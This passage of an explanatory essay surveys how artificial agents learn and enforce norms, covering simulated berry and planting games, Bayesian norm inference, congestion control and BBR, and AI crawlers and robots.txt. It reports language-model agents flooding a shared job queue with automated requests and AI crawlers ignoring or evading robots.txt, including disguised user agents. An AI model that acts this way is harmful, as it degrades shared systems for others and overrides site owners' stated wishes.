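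They therefore also tested agents one at a time, in an empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent, and measured how soon the agent ate or fired. The agents did not learn during these tests. Those trained with the silly rule fired at the marked agent sooner, and took longer to eat the poisonous berry, than those trained with the important rule.

However, the simulation makes it very easy to transfer punishment from one rule to another, because both taboos produce the same mark and a punisher never has to recognize the violation itself. If each taboo produced a different mark, agents would have to learn to respond to both, and practice with one might help less with the other. Transfer is also likely to be weaker when violations are hard to spot. A fishery inspector who is good at weighing catches may not be good at finding illegal nets. *Individuals adapt how they punish social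 norm violations through social observation* explores whether people who watch others punish certain violations derive general rules of enforcement and apply them to new violations.

The size of the benefit also depends on the setting. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) varied the number of players, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison takes effect in an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. The silly rule tended to help more when there were more players or when the poisonous berry was harder to identify, but the pattern was uneven. Among groups of six to ten players, the benefit was largest at eight, the number in the main experiment.

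The 2020 version also reports that some populations with only the important rule went back to firing at unmarked agents after learning to punish accurately. Populations with the silly rule did not. Köster and colleagues suggest that the extra practice may have consolidated accurate punishment, but they did not test this.

### A rule and a bounty from outside

Köster and colleagues set the taboos themselves, and their agents earn 15 points each time they enforce one. The researchers concede that they have not shown that punishment would evolve. They showed that agents discover the large reward for punishing faster when more rules give them chances to punish. Without that reward, a punisher would lose 20 points with every hit, and agents would presumably stop firing, as they did when nothing was taboo.

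The reward also removes the incentive for second-order free-riding, which undermined enforcement in the fishery model and in Axelrod's norms game. An agent that leaves the punishing to others misses out on 15 points. These results therefore cannot show how a group would keep its enforcers if enforcing put them at a disadvantage.

Such rewards existed in medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared which acts were unlawful, and private citizens could take an outlaw's property without repercussions. As with the beam, the enforcer's reward came from the offender, so nobody had to raise money for enforcement. But this income shrinks as compliance improves. If keeping watch took time away from foraging, agents would watch less once offenders became rare, and some offending would probably persist.

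Köster and colleagues consider where a reward for punishing might come from if nobody supplied it. People who help a victim retaliate may receive something from the victim in return. A group may also punish those who fail to punish, as in Axelrod's metanorm. The researchers conjecture that if agents were also marked for ignoring an offender, others would learn to punish them too. But agents would still be rewarded for hitting a marked agent, so this would not explain why agents punish when doing so leaves them worse off.

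All the agents in a population learn in the same way and from the same kinds of reward, so the experiments do not show what a developer could gain with a different agent. Given the payoffs, an agent that already knew what the colours meant would avoid the poisonous berry everywhere and eat the harmless taboo berry when nobody was close enough to see the mark.

### Learning what others disapprove of

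Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the agents work out what counts as a breach. The researchers have in mind machines, such as self-driving cars, from competing companies that keep their rewards and policies private. The cars could still record every time one driver honks at another, and human drivers could take part by honking.

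In the simulations, an agent can hit any neighbour within range of its beam. Each such opportunity counts as disapproval if the agent fires and as approval if it doesn't. All agents receive a record of every opportunity, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. Each agent trains its own classifier on these records, a neural network that takes in a view of a situation and estimates the probability that an agent in it would fire.

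The agent's own rewards then change as follows:

- it gains α if it fires when its classifier puts this probability at 50 percent or more;
- it loses β if it fires when the probability is lower;
- nothing changes if it does not fire.

In most of the experiments, β is twice α. An agent therefore has a reason to punish whatever the group usually punishes, but nobody tells it what that is. It also has a reason to behave in ways the group approves of, because a hit freezes it for 25 steps. A second hit while it is still marked from the first deducts 10 points and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

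In the planting game, 16 agents eat berries and can replant any patch in red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. If growth is proportional to this share, a field split equally between the three colours produces a third as many berries as a field of one colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green.

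The agents therefore face two problems. The start-up problem is to agree on a colour as a convention, although the agents disagree about which would be best. The free-rider problem is a social dilemma, because everyone would rather eat than spend time planting. Agents take on the colour they last planted and tend to turn grey when they eat, which makes free riders easy to recognize.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran this game 20 times. When agents had the classifiers, the most common colour came to cover more than half the field on average, and the group earned a higher total reward than agents without them. This total includes the losses from punishment but not the internal rewards for agreeing with the classifier. In 10 runs of a second game, agents had to clean up one of two kinds of pollution to make apples grow, and cleaning both equally was useless. The classifiers helped agents concentrate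 on one kind and again raised the total reward.

Agents with classifiers did better by changing whom they hit, not by fighting less. They fired about as often as the others in the planting game and more often in the cleaning game. Free riders and agents that planted the second most common colour now faced a greater risk of being hit than agents that planted the dominant colour, and so had a reason to switch.

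### Why different runs settle on different norms

Different runs of the planting game settled on different colours, often on blue, even though a red field would be at least as good as a blue one for every agent and twice as good for half of them. The agents' classifiers amplify whatever pattern of punishment appears first, which Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect, and nothing in the agents' design steers them towards the best norm.

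The way the classifiers learn can make a small difference in shooting rates decisive. Agents shoot in only a small share of cases, so training gives records of shooting and of not shooting equal total weight. The classifier therefore predicts disapproval wherever agents shoot more often than average, even if they rarely shoot there. If agents at first happen to shoot at grey neighbours in 3 percent of cases and at blue ones in 2 percent, an accurate classifier labels shooting at grey agents as normal and shooting at blue ones as abnormal. Each agent now gains α by hitting a grey neighbour and loses 2α by hitting a blue one, so the gap between the two rates widens. More agents plant blue to avoid punishment, and blue berries grow faster as they spread.

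Once a run settled on one colour, the field changed little, apart from a slight drift away from blue. A newcomer that prefers red would find that blue berries grow fastest and would risk punishment for replanting them in red.

The norm also depends on freezing the classifiers after 50 million steps. When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifiers in the cleaning game keep learning, the total reward rose sharply but soon fell. They could not establish the cause but offer two possible explanations. Once free riders disappear, the classifiers get no new examples of free riders being punished and may stop classifying free-riding as disapproved, so it can return. Alternatively, agents that have switched to cleaning may still get hit by accident, which would teach the classifiers to classify cleaning as disapproved.

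If the first explanation is right, the norm weakens for much the same reason as in Axelrod's norms game, where vengefulness drifts because nobody is left to punish. Freezing the classifiers preserves the norm, but the agents then cannot learn new standards if circumstances change.

The records do not have to be fully public. Agents whose classifiers learned only from sanctions they experienced themselves still did better than agents without classifiers, though not as well as agents with access to all the records. The balance between α and β mattered little. Vinitsky and colleagues set both to 0.9, less than the reward for an apple, so agents could gain by shooting a rival over an apple even when their classifiers predicted disapproval. The total reward was slightly lower but still higher than without classifiers.

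These agents learn which behaviour to punish, but their motivation to punish in line with the group is still built in. The reported experiments compare groups in which every agent has a classifier with groups in which none does, so they do not show how an agent without one would fare among agents that have one. By leaving out the classifier, a developer might spare an agent the time that others spend on enforcement while still letting it benefit from the norm, because the only reward for punishing comes from the agent's own design.

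Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their method could select harmful or unfair norms in some games. The method also works only for behaviour that leaves a visible trace, because the classifiers receive a single image of each situation and would have much less information without the colours that show what agents have just done.

### Inferring norms from behaviour

Agents can learn what a group disapproves of from what its members avoid, as well as from what they punish. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024), agents infer norms by watching one another, without any punishment. Each agent assumes that the others pursue their own interests within a shared set of norms. If an agent that likes apples keeps walking past an apple tree on someone else's land, observers find it more plausible that a rule forbids taking those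 apples.

The learner considers 68 possible norms. Some are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory. Others are obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 percent polluted. For each norm, the learner works out how an agent that followed it would plan its actions, and then applies Bayes' rule:

new probability of the norm ∝ old probability × probability of the observed actions if the norm holds.

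Suppose a newcomer starts out believing there is a 5 percent chance that a rule forbids taking other agents' apples. It assumes that an agent leaves those apples alone 95 percent of the time if the rule exists and half the time if it doesn't. Each time the newcomer sees an agent leave them alone, the odds that the rule exists rise by a factor of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Ten such observations in a row raise the probability above 95 percent. Each time it sees an agent take an apple, the odds fall by a factor of 10, which cancels nearly four of the earlier observations.

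In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. On average over 13 runs, the results were:

| Steps observed | Share of the five norms learned | Share of learned norms that others really followed |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

A norm counts as learned once its probability reaches 95 percent. Oldenburg and Tan's learner needed only 300 steps, whereas Köster and colleagues' agents took hundreds of millions. But the learner can already plan its actions and starts with a list of possible norms, while the agents start with raw pixels and have to learn how to move.

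By the end, the learner had adopted about four of the five real norms, but also roughly nine that did not exist. Some of these false norms came from accidental regularities. For example, the cleaners kept the river clean enough that no agent ever moved while the river was more than 55 percent polluted, so the learner sometimes concluded that moving was forbidden above that level. Other mistakes came from overlapping norms, since agents that clean the river at 30 percent pollution also appear to follow a rule to clean it at 40 percent.

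The learner had the opposite problem with a rule that farmers must pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to run after their cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that there was no such rule. After 300 steps, its average confidence in the rule was only 40 percent.

### Complying without sanctions

Oldenburg and Tan's agents comply because breaking a norm they believe in lowers their reward by design. In the general model, the expected loss is the cost C of a violation times the probability P that the norm exists. An agent that would gain g by breaking the norm therefore complies if

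P ≥ g/C.

This has the same form as the tipping share, with the agent's belief in place of the share of others who comply. In the experiments, agents use simpler methods, either obeying every norm above a certain probability or regularly choosing norms at random, favoring more probable ones.

How many others comply still matters, because their behaviour is the evidence for the norm. In the apple example, suppose that a share x of the agents follows the rule and the rest take the apples half the time. An observer then sees restraint in a share 0.5 + 0.45x of cases, and its belief in the rule tends to grow only if

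(0.5 + 0.45x) × ln 1.9 > (0.5 − 0.45x) × ln 10,

that is, if x is above about 63 percent. Below this share, newcomers tend to conclude that there is no rule, and then they take the apples too. Compliance can thus have a tipping share even when nobody punishes anyone. The exact figure depends on the assumed probabilities, but Oldenburg and Tan similarly expect norms to sustain themselves only when compliance is high enough.

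One experiment tested whether norms could outlast the agents that first followed them. In groups of six, each agent that reached the end of its life was replaced by a new one that knew none of the norms. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even with lifespans of only 50 steps. The obligations mostly faded even with lifespans of 600 steps, though no agent set out to break them. The obligations applied only to certain roles, so a newcomer had just one older agent to learn from. Agents also chose again every ten steps which norms to follow, so they often abandoned long tasks such as cleaning the river, and others saw less evidence of the obligation.

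Norms also appeared in groups of three learners that started without any. An agent would try out a norm it thought possible, the others would take its behaviour as evidence for that norm, and they eventually agreed. Many of the resulting norms were silly, meaning they had no useful function, because the agents valued compliance for its own sake.

A developer can defect in this system by setting its agent's violation cost to zero. The agent then takes apples anywhere, and no other agent retaliates. The others may misread its thefts as evidence that the rule does not exist. Oldenburg and Tan recognize that sanctions matter when designers cannot control other agents' motivations. They note that in their model, a sanction would give a potential offender a reason to comply and give everyone who sees it evidence of the norm.

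### Silly norms for language models

Oldenburg and Tan also suggest using language models to learn norms. A language model could propose likely norms as a starting point, or judge whether an action complies with a norm written in ordinary language. This would avoid having to list every possible norm in advance, as they did with their 68 norms.

Language models have already read about most human norms, so a model that behaves politely in a new group may be repeating what it learned in training. To test whether models can learn a norm from the group itself, *Reading the Room* (2026) constructs 48 silly norms that are unlikely to appear in training data and places the models in a community that debates and enforces them. Some are ordinary writing instructions, such as using more than 400 words, which the model never sees and has to infer from how the community interacts. Others involve made-up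 words.

*Reading the Room* uses arbitrary rules so that a model that follows a norm must have learned it from the community. In the berry experiments, arbitrary rules instead gave agents practice in punishing. The test in *Reading the Room* measures whether a model picks up and follows a norm, not whether it would give up some of its own reward to punish others, as language-model agents can do in simulated fisheries.

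## Internet senders that slow down for one another

Most of the agents discussed so far exist only in simulations or in theory. Real computers on the internet follow a rule called congestion control, which makes them send data more slowly when the network is overloaded. The rule is part of the sender's own software, usually its version of TCP, the protocol that splits data into packets and resends any that go missing. The network generally does not enforce the rule, so a company that runs a website can install software that slows down less, and most routers will carry its packets like any others.

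In October 1986, the data rate between two sites in Berkeley about 400 yards apart fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. A router stores packets in a buffer when they arrive faster than the next link can carry them, and drops packets once the buffer is full. Senders reacted to missing packets by sending more copies, which kept the buffers full. In 1988, the computer scientist Van Jacobson published the rule that senders adopted in response, which is to treat a lost packet as a sign of overload and slow down. *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* (Mishra, Tiu and Leong, 2022) suggests that there has been no such collapse for many years because the vast majority of traffic followed well-understood versions of this rule.

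### What a sender gains by slowing down less

In the classic version, known as Reno, each sender limits how many packets it has in transit. It raises this limit, called the window, by one packet per round trip and halves it after a loss. Suppose a sender cuts its window by a fraction b instead. If the window peaks at W packets, it drops to (1 − b)W and needs bW round trips to recover. The average window is (1 − b/2)W, so the sender transmits b(1 − b/2)W² packets between losses. If the network drops a share p of packets, that number equals 1/p, and the average window is

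√[(1 − b/2)/(b·p)].

For a sender that halves its window, this is √(1.5/p). For one that cuts it by an eighth, it is √(7.5/p), or about 2.2 times as much. If ten senders with equal loss rates and round-trip times share a link of 100 Mbit/s, their rates in Mbit/s are:

| Senders that cut by an eighth | Rate of each of them | Rate of each sender that cuts by half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10.0 |
| 1 | 19.9 | 8.9 |
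| 5 | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| 9 | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | – |

A sender that defects alone doubles its rate, while each of the others loses only about a tenth of its rate and cannot tell why. A sender gains by switching no matter how many others have already switched, so there is no threshold share at which the incentive reverses. Once all ten have switched, each is back at 10 Mbit/s, but the network drops five times as many packets as before.

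The result depends on how packet losses are distributed among the senders. If all ten lost packets at the same moments, the lone defector would get about 36 Mbit/s, five times as much as each of the others.

An algorithm called CUBIC, which cuts the window by 30 percent instead of 50, largely replaced Reno and its successor New Reno. CUBIC works much better on fast long-distance links, but Mishra and colleagues think it spread partly because it was aggressive towards Reno traffic, which left operators who cared about speed little choice but to switch. CUBIC then became the standard by which engineers judge newer algorithms.

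### When selfish senders still share well

In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, Akella, Seshan and colleagues (2002) asked what would happen if every sender tuned its own congestion control to maximize its speed. In their game, a sender chooses how fast to raise its window and how far to cut it. The Nash equilibria were reasonably efficient with older software and simple routers that drop packets only when the buffer is full, but very inefficient with newer software.

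The difference lies in how senders recover from losses. After losing several packets at once, a Reno sender often had to wait for a timer to run out before it could continue, so a sender that was too aggressive slowed itself down. A later improvement called SACK lets the receiver report exactly which packets have arrived, so the sender can replace the missing ones without stopping. Nobody had designed the delay as a sanction, but it gave senders a reason for restraint, which SACK removed.

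Akella and colleagues found that a simple change to routers could restore efficiency. The change builds on CHOKe, a method in which a router with a long queue compares each arriving packet with one picked at random from the queue and drops both if they belong to the same transfer. The router does not need a list of offenders. In the example above, where the defector's packets fill 20 percent of the queue, each new packet from the defector would have a one in five chance of a match, compared with about one in eleven for a packet from any other sender. Shenker's *Making Greed Work in Networks* likewise concludes that the outcome of selfish sending depends crucially on how the network's switches serve traffic.

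### How BBR sets its rate

In 2016, Google introduced BBR, an algorithm that departed much further from the old rule. The name is short for "bottleneck bandwidth and round-trip propagation time", the two quantities it estimates. The sender measures how fast its packets get through, takes the highest recent figure as the available bandwidth, and transmits at that rate. In one round trip out of eight, it sends 25 percent faster to see whether more gets through, and in the next it sends 25 percent slower to clear any queue it has created. About every ten seconds, it reduces its packets in transit to four for at least 200 milliseconds to measure the round-trip time without its own packets in the queue.

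The first version largely ignores lost packets. It restrains itself mainly by capping unacknowledged data at twice the product of the estimated bandwidth and round-trip time. That product is the amount of data that fills the path without creating a queue. At 50 Mbit/s and 40 milliseconds, it is 250 kilobytes, so the cap is 500 kilobytes.

Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control*, ran a single BBR transfer against 16 CUBIC transfers on a slow link with a large buffer. The BBR transfer took about 40 percent of the capacity, compared with an equal share of 6 percent. An early Google presentation had shown one BBR transfer getting 40 percent against a single CUBIC transfer, which suggested that BBR left its competitors more than an equal share. BBR's share is about the same whether it has one competitor or 16.

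To see why, suppose that the buffer holds q packets and is usually full, that the link carries c packets per second, and that almost all the delay comes from queueing. Let p be the older transfers' combined share of the queue and the link. When the BBR sender pauses to measure the round-trip time, the others' pq packets are still in the queue, so it measures pq/c. Its bandwidth is (1 − p)c, and its cap is therefore

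2 × (pq/c) × (1 − p)c = 2p(1 − p)q.

Each time the BBR sender speeds up to probe, the buffer overflows and all the senders lose packets. The older senders then slow down but the BBR sender does not, so its share grows until its own (1 − p)q packets reach the cap. The calculation puts this at p = 1/2, regardless of the number of competitors. In practice BBR gets somewhat less than half, because every ten seconds it almost stops sending while the queue drains. When Ware and colleagues doubled the cap, BBR's share rose towards three-quarters, as the calculation predicts.

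Google's engineers had described the cap as a safety mechanism for networks that delay acknowledgements, not as a way to divide capacity. A developer can therefore disadvantage other senders without intending to.

### Why BBR may stop spreading

Companies that adopted BBR, such as Dropbox and Spotify, mostly cited better speed as the reason. Mishra and colleagues modelled the choice between BBR and CUBIC as a game in which each website's operator wants the fastest transfers. They found that BBR's advantage shrinks as more websites use it, because BBR transfers increasingly compete with one another.

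To simplify the result above, suppose ten transfers share 100 Mbit/s, and those that use BBR always get half of it between them. A lone BBR transfer gets 50 Mbit/s and each CUBIC transfer gets 5.6. With five of each, every transfer gets 10. If a sixth switches to BBR, it shares 50 with five others and drops to 8.3. If one of the five BBR transfers switches back to CUBIC, it also drops to 8.3. Five of each is therefore a stable equilibrium.

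Here, each defection makes the next one less attractive, so defection stops spreading without any punishment. The tipping model works the opposite way, since compliance becomes more attractive as it spreads and the mixed state is unstable. This case also differs from cutting the window by an eighth, which benefits the sender at every level of adoption.

In Mishra and colleagues' model, BBR's combined share depends on the size of the buffer. By their equations, BBR accounts for about 63 to 74 percent of transfers if the buffer holds twice the data needed to fill the path, and about 34 to 55 percent if it holds ten times as much. Where the share falls within each range depends on whether CUBIC transfers slow down all at once or one at a time.

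They tested the predictions with 50 transfers on links of 50 and 100 Mbit/s, trying every split between the two algorithms. The equilibria fell in the predicted ranges except when buffers were very large. There was often more than one equilibrium, since switching algorithms makes little difference near the balance point. Mixed equilibria also existed in another test, where 30 transfers had different round-trip times. The transfers that stayed with CUBIC were always those with the shortest round trips, for which CUBIC works best.

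All the tests used long transfers, and real links carry far more than 50 transfers at a time, many of them brief. Mishra (2021), in *The game theory behind running CUBIC and BBR on the Internet*, advised taking such predictions "with a pinch of salt". Under the same argument, BBR could also take over completely wherever it keeps its advantage until the last sender has switched. Srivastava, Fund and Panwar (2023) raise that possibility for part of the network in *Some of the Internet may be Heading Towards BBR Dominance*.

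### Who uses BBR now

In a 2019 census of the 20,000 most popular websites, Mishra and Sun estimated that BBR carried more than 40 percent of internet traffic, and they expected it to replace CUBIC. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues repeated the census in 2023 (*Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby*, 2024). In measurements from Ohio, the region where BBR was most common, BBR's share of websites had fallen from 18 to 15.5 percent, while CUBIC had 41 percent.

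BBR's share of traffic is harder to establish. *Nebby* lists the algorithms of the nine largest sources of traffic, and three of them use a version of BBR: Google with about 14 percent of all traffic, Amazon with 4 and Prime Video with 3. For BBR to reach 40 percent, it would have to carry about 44 percent of the traffic from outside the top nine. That is possible, because video services tend to choose BBR and send a lot of data. However, *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (2026) calls CUBIC the dominant algorithm on today's internet.

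Mishra and colleagues see the 2023 figures as a sign that their forecast of a mixed internet may be right. The figures fit the forecast but are weak evidence for the mechanism behind it. Only about half the websites were in both censuses, and the method could not identify the algorithm of 17.5 percent of sites. Many of the sites that went back from BBR to CUBIC were customers of one hosting company, Cloudflare, whose decision may account for much of the change. Website operators also consider more than speed. Amazon's site used BBR in every region measured except Mumbai, where it used CUBIC, and several video services sent video with BBR and advertisements with CUBIC.

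### Newer versions and a standard

Google released a second version of BBR in 2019 and a third in 2023. *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2024) describes an algorithm that uses packet loss as well as delivery rate and round-trip time. According to the software company Fora Soft, version 3 limits its data in transit when more than 2 percent of packets are lost in a round trip. Despite this added restraint, version 3's speed on YouTube is within 1 percent of version 1's.

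Others have been slow to follow. In the 2023 census, 86 percent of the sites that had used version 1 in 2019 still used it, and most users of version 2 were new to BBR. In Mishra, Tiu and Leong's tests, the equilibrium had more CUBIC transfers with version 2 than with version 1, as one would expect of a less aggressive algorithm. Version 3 coexists better with CUBIC than version 1, but in laboratory tests it was still quite unfair to CUBIC in a range of settings.

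The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has no power to stop a company from deploying an algorithm. In 2025 it issued RFC 9743, new guidance for anyone proposing an algorithm, which calls for thorough testing to make sure that the algorithm does not harm existing traffic or risk another collapse. By then, Google had been running BBR for nine years. An IETF working group adopted BBR as a work item in October 2024 (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026, *BBR Congestion Control Draft*) and intends to publish it as an experimental document, but the draft was still under revision in July 2026.

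### Is BBR unfair?

Critics of BBR cite results like the 40 percent figure from Ware and colleagues. The effect can be worse when buffers are small, because BBR's probing causes bursts of losses that leave CUBIC and Reno transfers with almost no bandwidth.

Google's Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's developers, responded to Mishra, Tiu and Leong's paper in a mailing-list discussion that Taht (2022) started. Cardwell wrote that BBR was meant to cope with the losses that occur when short transfers, such as web pages, come and go, and never to outrun CUBIC in long, steady transfers. On a path with a round trip of 100 milliseconds and a fair share of 10 Gbit/s, CUBIC cannot use its share if new transfers cause a loss more often than about every 40 seconds. On a typical home connection, the limit is about two seconds. By this account, CUBIC often leaves capacity unused, and BBR can use it without harming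 other transfers.

Another participant objected that established senders ought to slow down to make room for newcomers. Cardwell agreed, and said the problem was how Reno and CUBIC slow down. They make the same cut whether one packet is missing or many.

APNIC's *Bytes from IETF 120* (2024) suggests that if engineers had called congestion control "performance optimization", they might have concentrated on adapting to each path instead of avoiding losses, which occur in most networks anyway. *Should BBR be the default TCP Congestion Control Protocol?* (2025) offers some evidence that BBR performs better than CUBIC. Downloads over a campus link averaged 905 Mbit/s with BBR and 860 with CUBIC, although BBR's delays were longer and more variable.

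Both sides can be right because they are considering different traffic. A BBR sender can speed up without slowing other senders if the link would otherwise be partly idle, but if long transfers already fill the link, any bandwidth it gains comes from them. The changes in versions 2 and 3 suggest that Google took the second case seriously.

A sender can also get more than its share of the link without changing its algorithm, by opening several connections that each follow the rule. In the ten-sender example, a sender that opens two ordinary connections gets 2/11 of the link, or 18 Mbit/s, almost as much as the one that cuts its window by an eighth. *Prudentia* (Philip, Athapathu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared whole services, and found that one popular file distribution service left competing applications with as little as 16 percent of their fair share.

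### Leaving the exploring to others

Senders on the internet react to congestion according to fixed formulas. *Adaptive Load Balancing* (Schaerf, Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) instead studies agents that learn where to send their jobs. In its simulations, 100 agents submit jobs to five machines, and the fastest machine is four times as fast as the slowest. Each machine divides its capacity equally among the jobs it is running. Agents know only how long their own past jobs took.

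An agent keeps a running estimate of each machine's time per unit of work, and chooses a machine with a probability proportional to

1/(estimated time)ⁿ.

If one machine seems to take 40 seconds and another 60, an agent with n = 4 picks the faster one 84 percent of the time and explores the slower one otherwise. An agent with n = 20 exploits what it already knows and picks the faster one practically always. A developer can turn the first kind of agent into the second by changing a single number, as with one of the deviants in the wind farm.

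Exploring matters because the load keeps changing. When it rises, the fastest machine becomes crowded and agents move to slower ones. When it falls, an agent that always picks the machine with the best record stays on a slower one, because the fast machine was crowded when the agent last used it. Agents that sometimes try other machines discover that the fast one is free again. They also take work off crowded machines, which helps the agents still using them.

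In one experiment, 90 agents explored and 10 behaved differently. The average times, in seconds per 1,000 units of work, were:

| What the 10 agents did | Time for the 10 | Time for the 90 explorers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the machine with the best record | 59.7 | 65.2 |
| Always used the fastest machine | 55.8 | 65.5 |
| Asked every machine how busy it was | 47.2 | 62.3 |

The agents in the first two rows benefit from other agents' exploration without exploring themselves. Those in the third row do best and also help the explorers, because they spread their jobs over the least crowded machines. An agent with better information can therefore gain without exploiting anyone.

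Schaerf and colleagues call the choice between exploring and exploiting an instance of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each agent does better by exploiting but all do worse if all of them exploit. But another of their experiments looks more like the competition between BBR and CUBIC. With 50 agents of each kind, mild exploiters did better than explorers. Once n reached about 7, the exploiters crowded one another on the same machines, and the explorers could take advantage of this. If that holds more generally, rigid exploiting would lose its advantage well before every agent adopted it, and some agents would keep exploring out of self-interest.

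### Identical agents at one queue

A stable mix requires some agents to choose differently from others, which is less likely when they all run on the same model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

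Asking more often may well help an agent if no others do it, just as cutting its window by only an eighth may help a lone sender. When all the agents do it, they flood the system, much as senders did in 1986 by answering lost packets with more packets. Jacobson's remedy would be easy to copy, for instance by having each agent wait longer after every refusal, but an agent that did so alone would probably fall behind.

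Anthropic attributes such failures to conformity. Agents with the same model and similar instructions tend to make the same choice even when they have many options. In an early version of another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their shared code the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where the agents could communicate, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time. The tipping model and the BBR game assume that agents switch a few at a time, so the payoffs can change before the next agents decide, but identical agents may all switch before any of them sees the result.

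Anthropic proposes a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, such as how often to send requests. It expects the forum's success to depend on the agents' instructions and motivations, and on how readily the underlying model cooperates. The account of the queue omits how many jobs the system could have handled without the flood, and whether any agent tried to limit its own submissions.

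## Web crawlers and the instructions in robots.txt

A developer's software can ignore the main rule for automated visitors to websites, just as it can ignore congestion control. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, often by following links. Site owners use a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. For example, an owner can let Google's crawler fetch everything but ask all other crawlers to stay out of one folder and wait 30 seconds between pages. If a crawler requests a page it was told to leave alone, the server normally sends it anyway.

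Site owners have used robots.txt files since 1994. The IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol (REP)* (RFC 9309, 2022) standardized the practice. It sets out rules that crawlers are "requested to honor" and adds that these are "not a form of access authorization". The rules apply to crawlers by name, and each crawler sends its name with every request in a line of text called the user agent. The crawler's developer writes that line and can just as easily copy an ordinary browser's.

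### What a developer gains by ignoring the file

AI developers use crawlers to collect training data and to look up current pages when a user asks a question. A developer that ignores robots.txt gets more pages for both purposes, and the extra pages are often among the best. According to *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a successor to the file, there were almost no restrictions on AI crawlers in April 2023. A year later, restrictions covered over 5 percent of the text in the training collections researchers examined, and over a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

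*Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites a study in which 10.6 percent of the million most popular sites completely barred GPTBot, which gathers training data for OpenAI. In another study it cites, 60.0 percent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. A developer that obeys robots.txt therefore gets a smaller and less reliable selection of news.

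There is little direct evidence of how much this affects an AI product. Some comes from Cloudflare, a network company with a commercial interest in the matter because it sells site owners tools for blocking crawlers. Its *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) reports that once Cloudflare had blocked all of Perplexity's attempts to fetch a page, the AI search service put together answers from other sources. These answers were less specific and lacked details from the original page.

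### Which crawlers obey

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled test, reported in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. They analysed 40 days of visits to 36 websites at their university, including visits by 130 crawlers that gave a known name. On one busy site, they also changed the robots.txt file every two weeks. They began with almost no restrictions, then asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, then limited most of them to one folder, and finally closed the whole site to most of them. At the university's request, the last two versions exempted eight crawlers, including Google's and Bing's.

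The researchers scored each crawler from 0 to 1 by the share of its behaviour that fitted the instruction. Under the full ban, for example, a crawler scored 1 if it fetched nothing but robots.txt itself. The averages, weighted by number of visits, were:

| Type of crawler | Wait 30 seconds | One folder only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| AI training data | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
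| AI search | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Search engines | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Search optimization | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Browsers run by a program | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| All types, including others | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers are less likely to obey stricter instructions. The score for waiting is high partly because many crawlers already left 30 seconds between pages before anyone asked them to. The low score for search engines under the full ban is also doubtful. All five search crawlers that the paper lists individually scored at least 0.36, so the average of 0.19 probably includes crawlers that the file exempted.

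Several AI crawlers went against the general pattern and scored higher under the stricter rule. GPTBot scored 0.31 when the file limited it to one folder and 1.00 when the file closed the whole site. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, went from 0.13 to 1.00. These crawlers may have been using an old copy of the file when the one-folder limit began. On other sites in the study, fewer than 40 percent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week.

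Crawlers whose developers had publicly promised to respect robots.txt were more likely to obey the full ban. Of the 18 such crawlers in the paper's detailed list, 11 scored above 0.9, while the other seven scored below 0.4, including Apple's, at 0.04. Among the ten crawlers whose developers had made no promise, or whose position was unknown, the highest score was 0.38.

Another program may have used a crawler's name, so a low score does not always mean that the named developer broke the rule. Kim and colleagues found signs of such impersonation for 18 crawlers, usually in only a few visits each, and the university's filters may have stopped other impostors. Missed breaches are harder to measure because a crawler that poses as a person's browser does not appear under its developer's name. A study of named crawlers can therefore miss the most deliberate breaches.

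### Pages fetched for one person

When someone asks an AI assistant a question, it may fetch a page immediately for that person alone. Developers disagree on whether robots.txt applies to these fetches. OpenAI says in its documentation that the rules "may not apply" because a person starts the fetch, while Anthropic makes no exception for such fetches. The disagreement matters more as this traffic grows, and Cloudflare reports that it increased more than 15-fold on its network during 2025.

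Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested these fetches between September and November 2026. They set up two websites and used the companies' APIs to ask AI services about pages on those sites. Each web address contained a tag identifying the service they were asking, so they could recognize that service's requests even if it hid its name.

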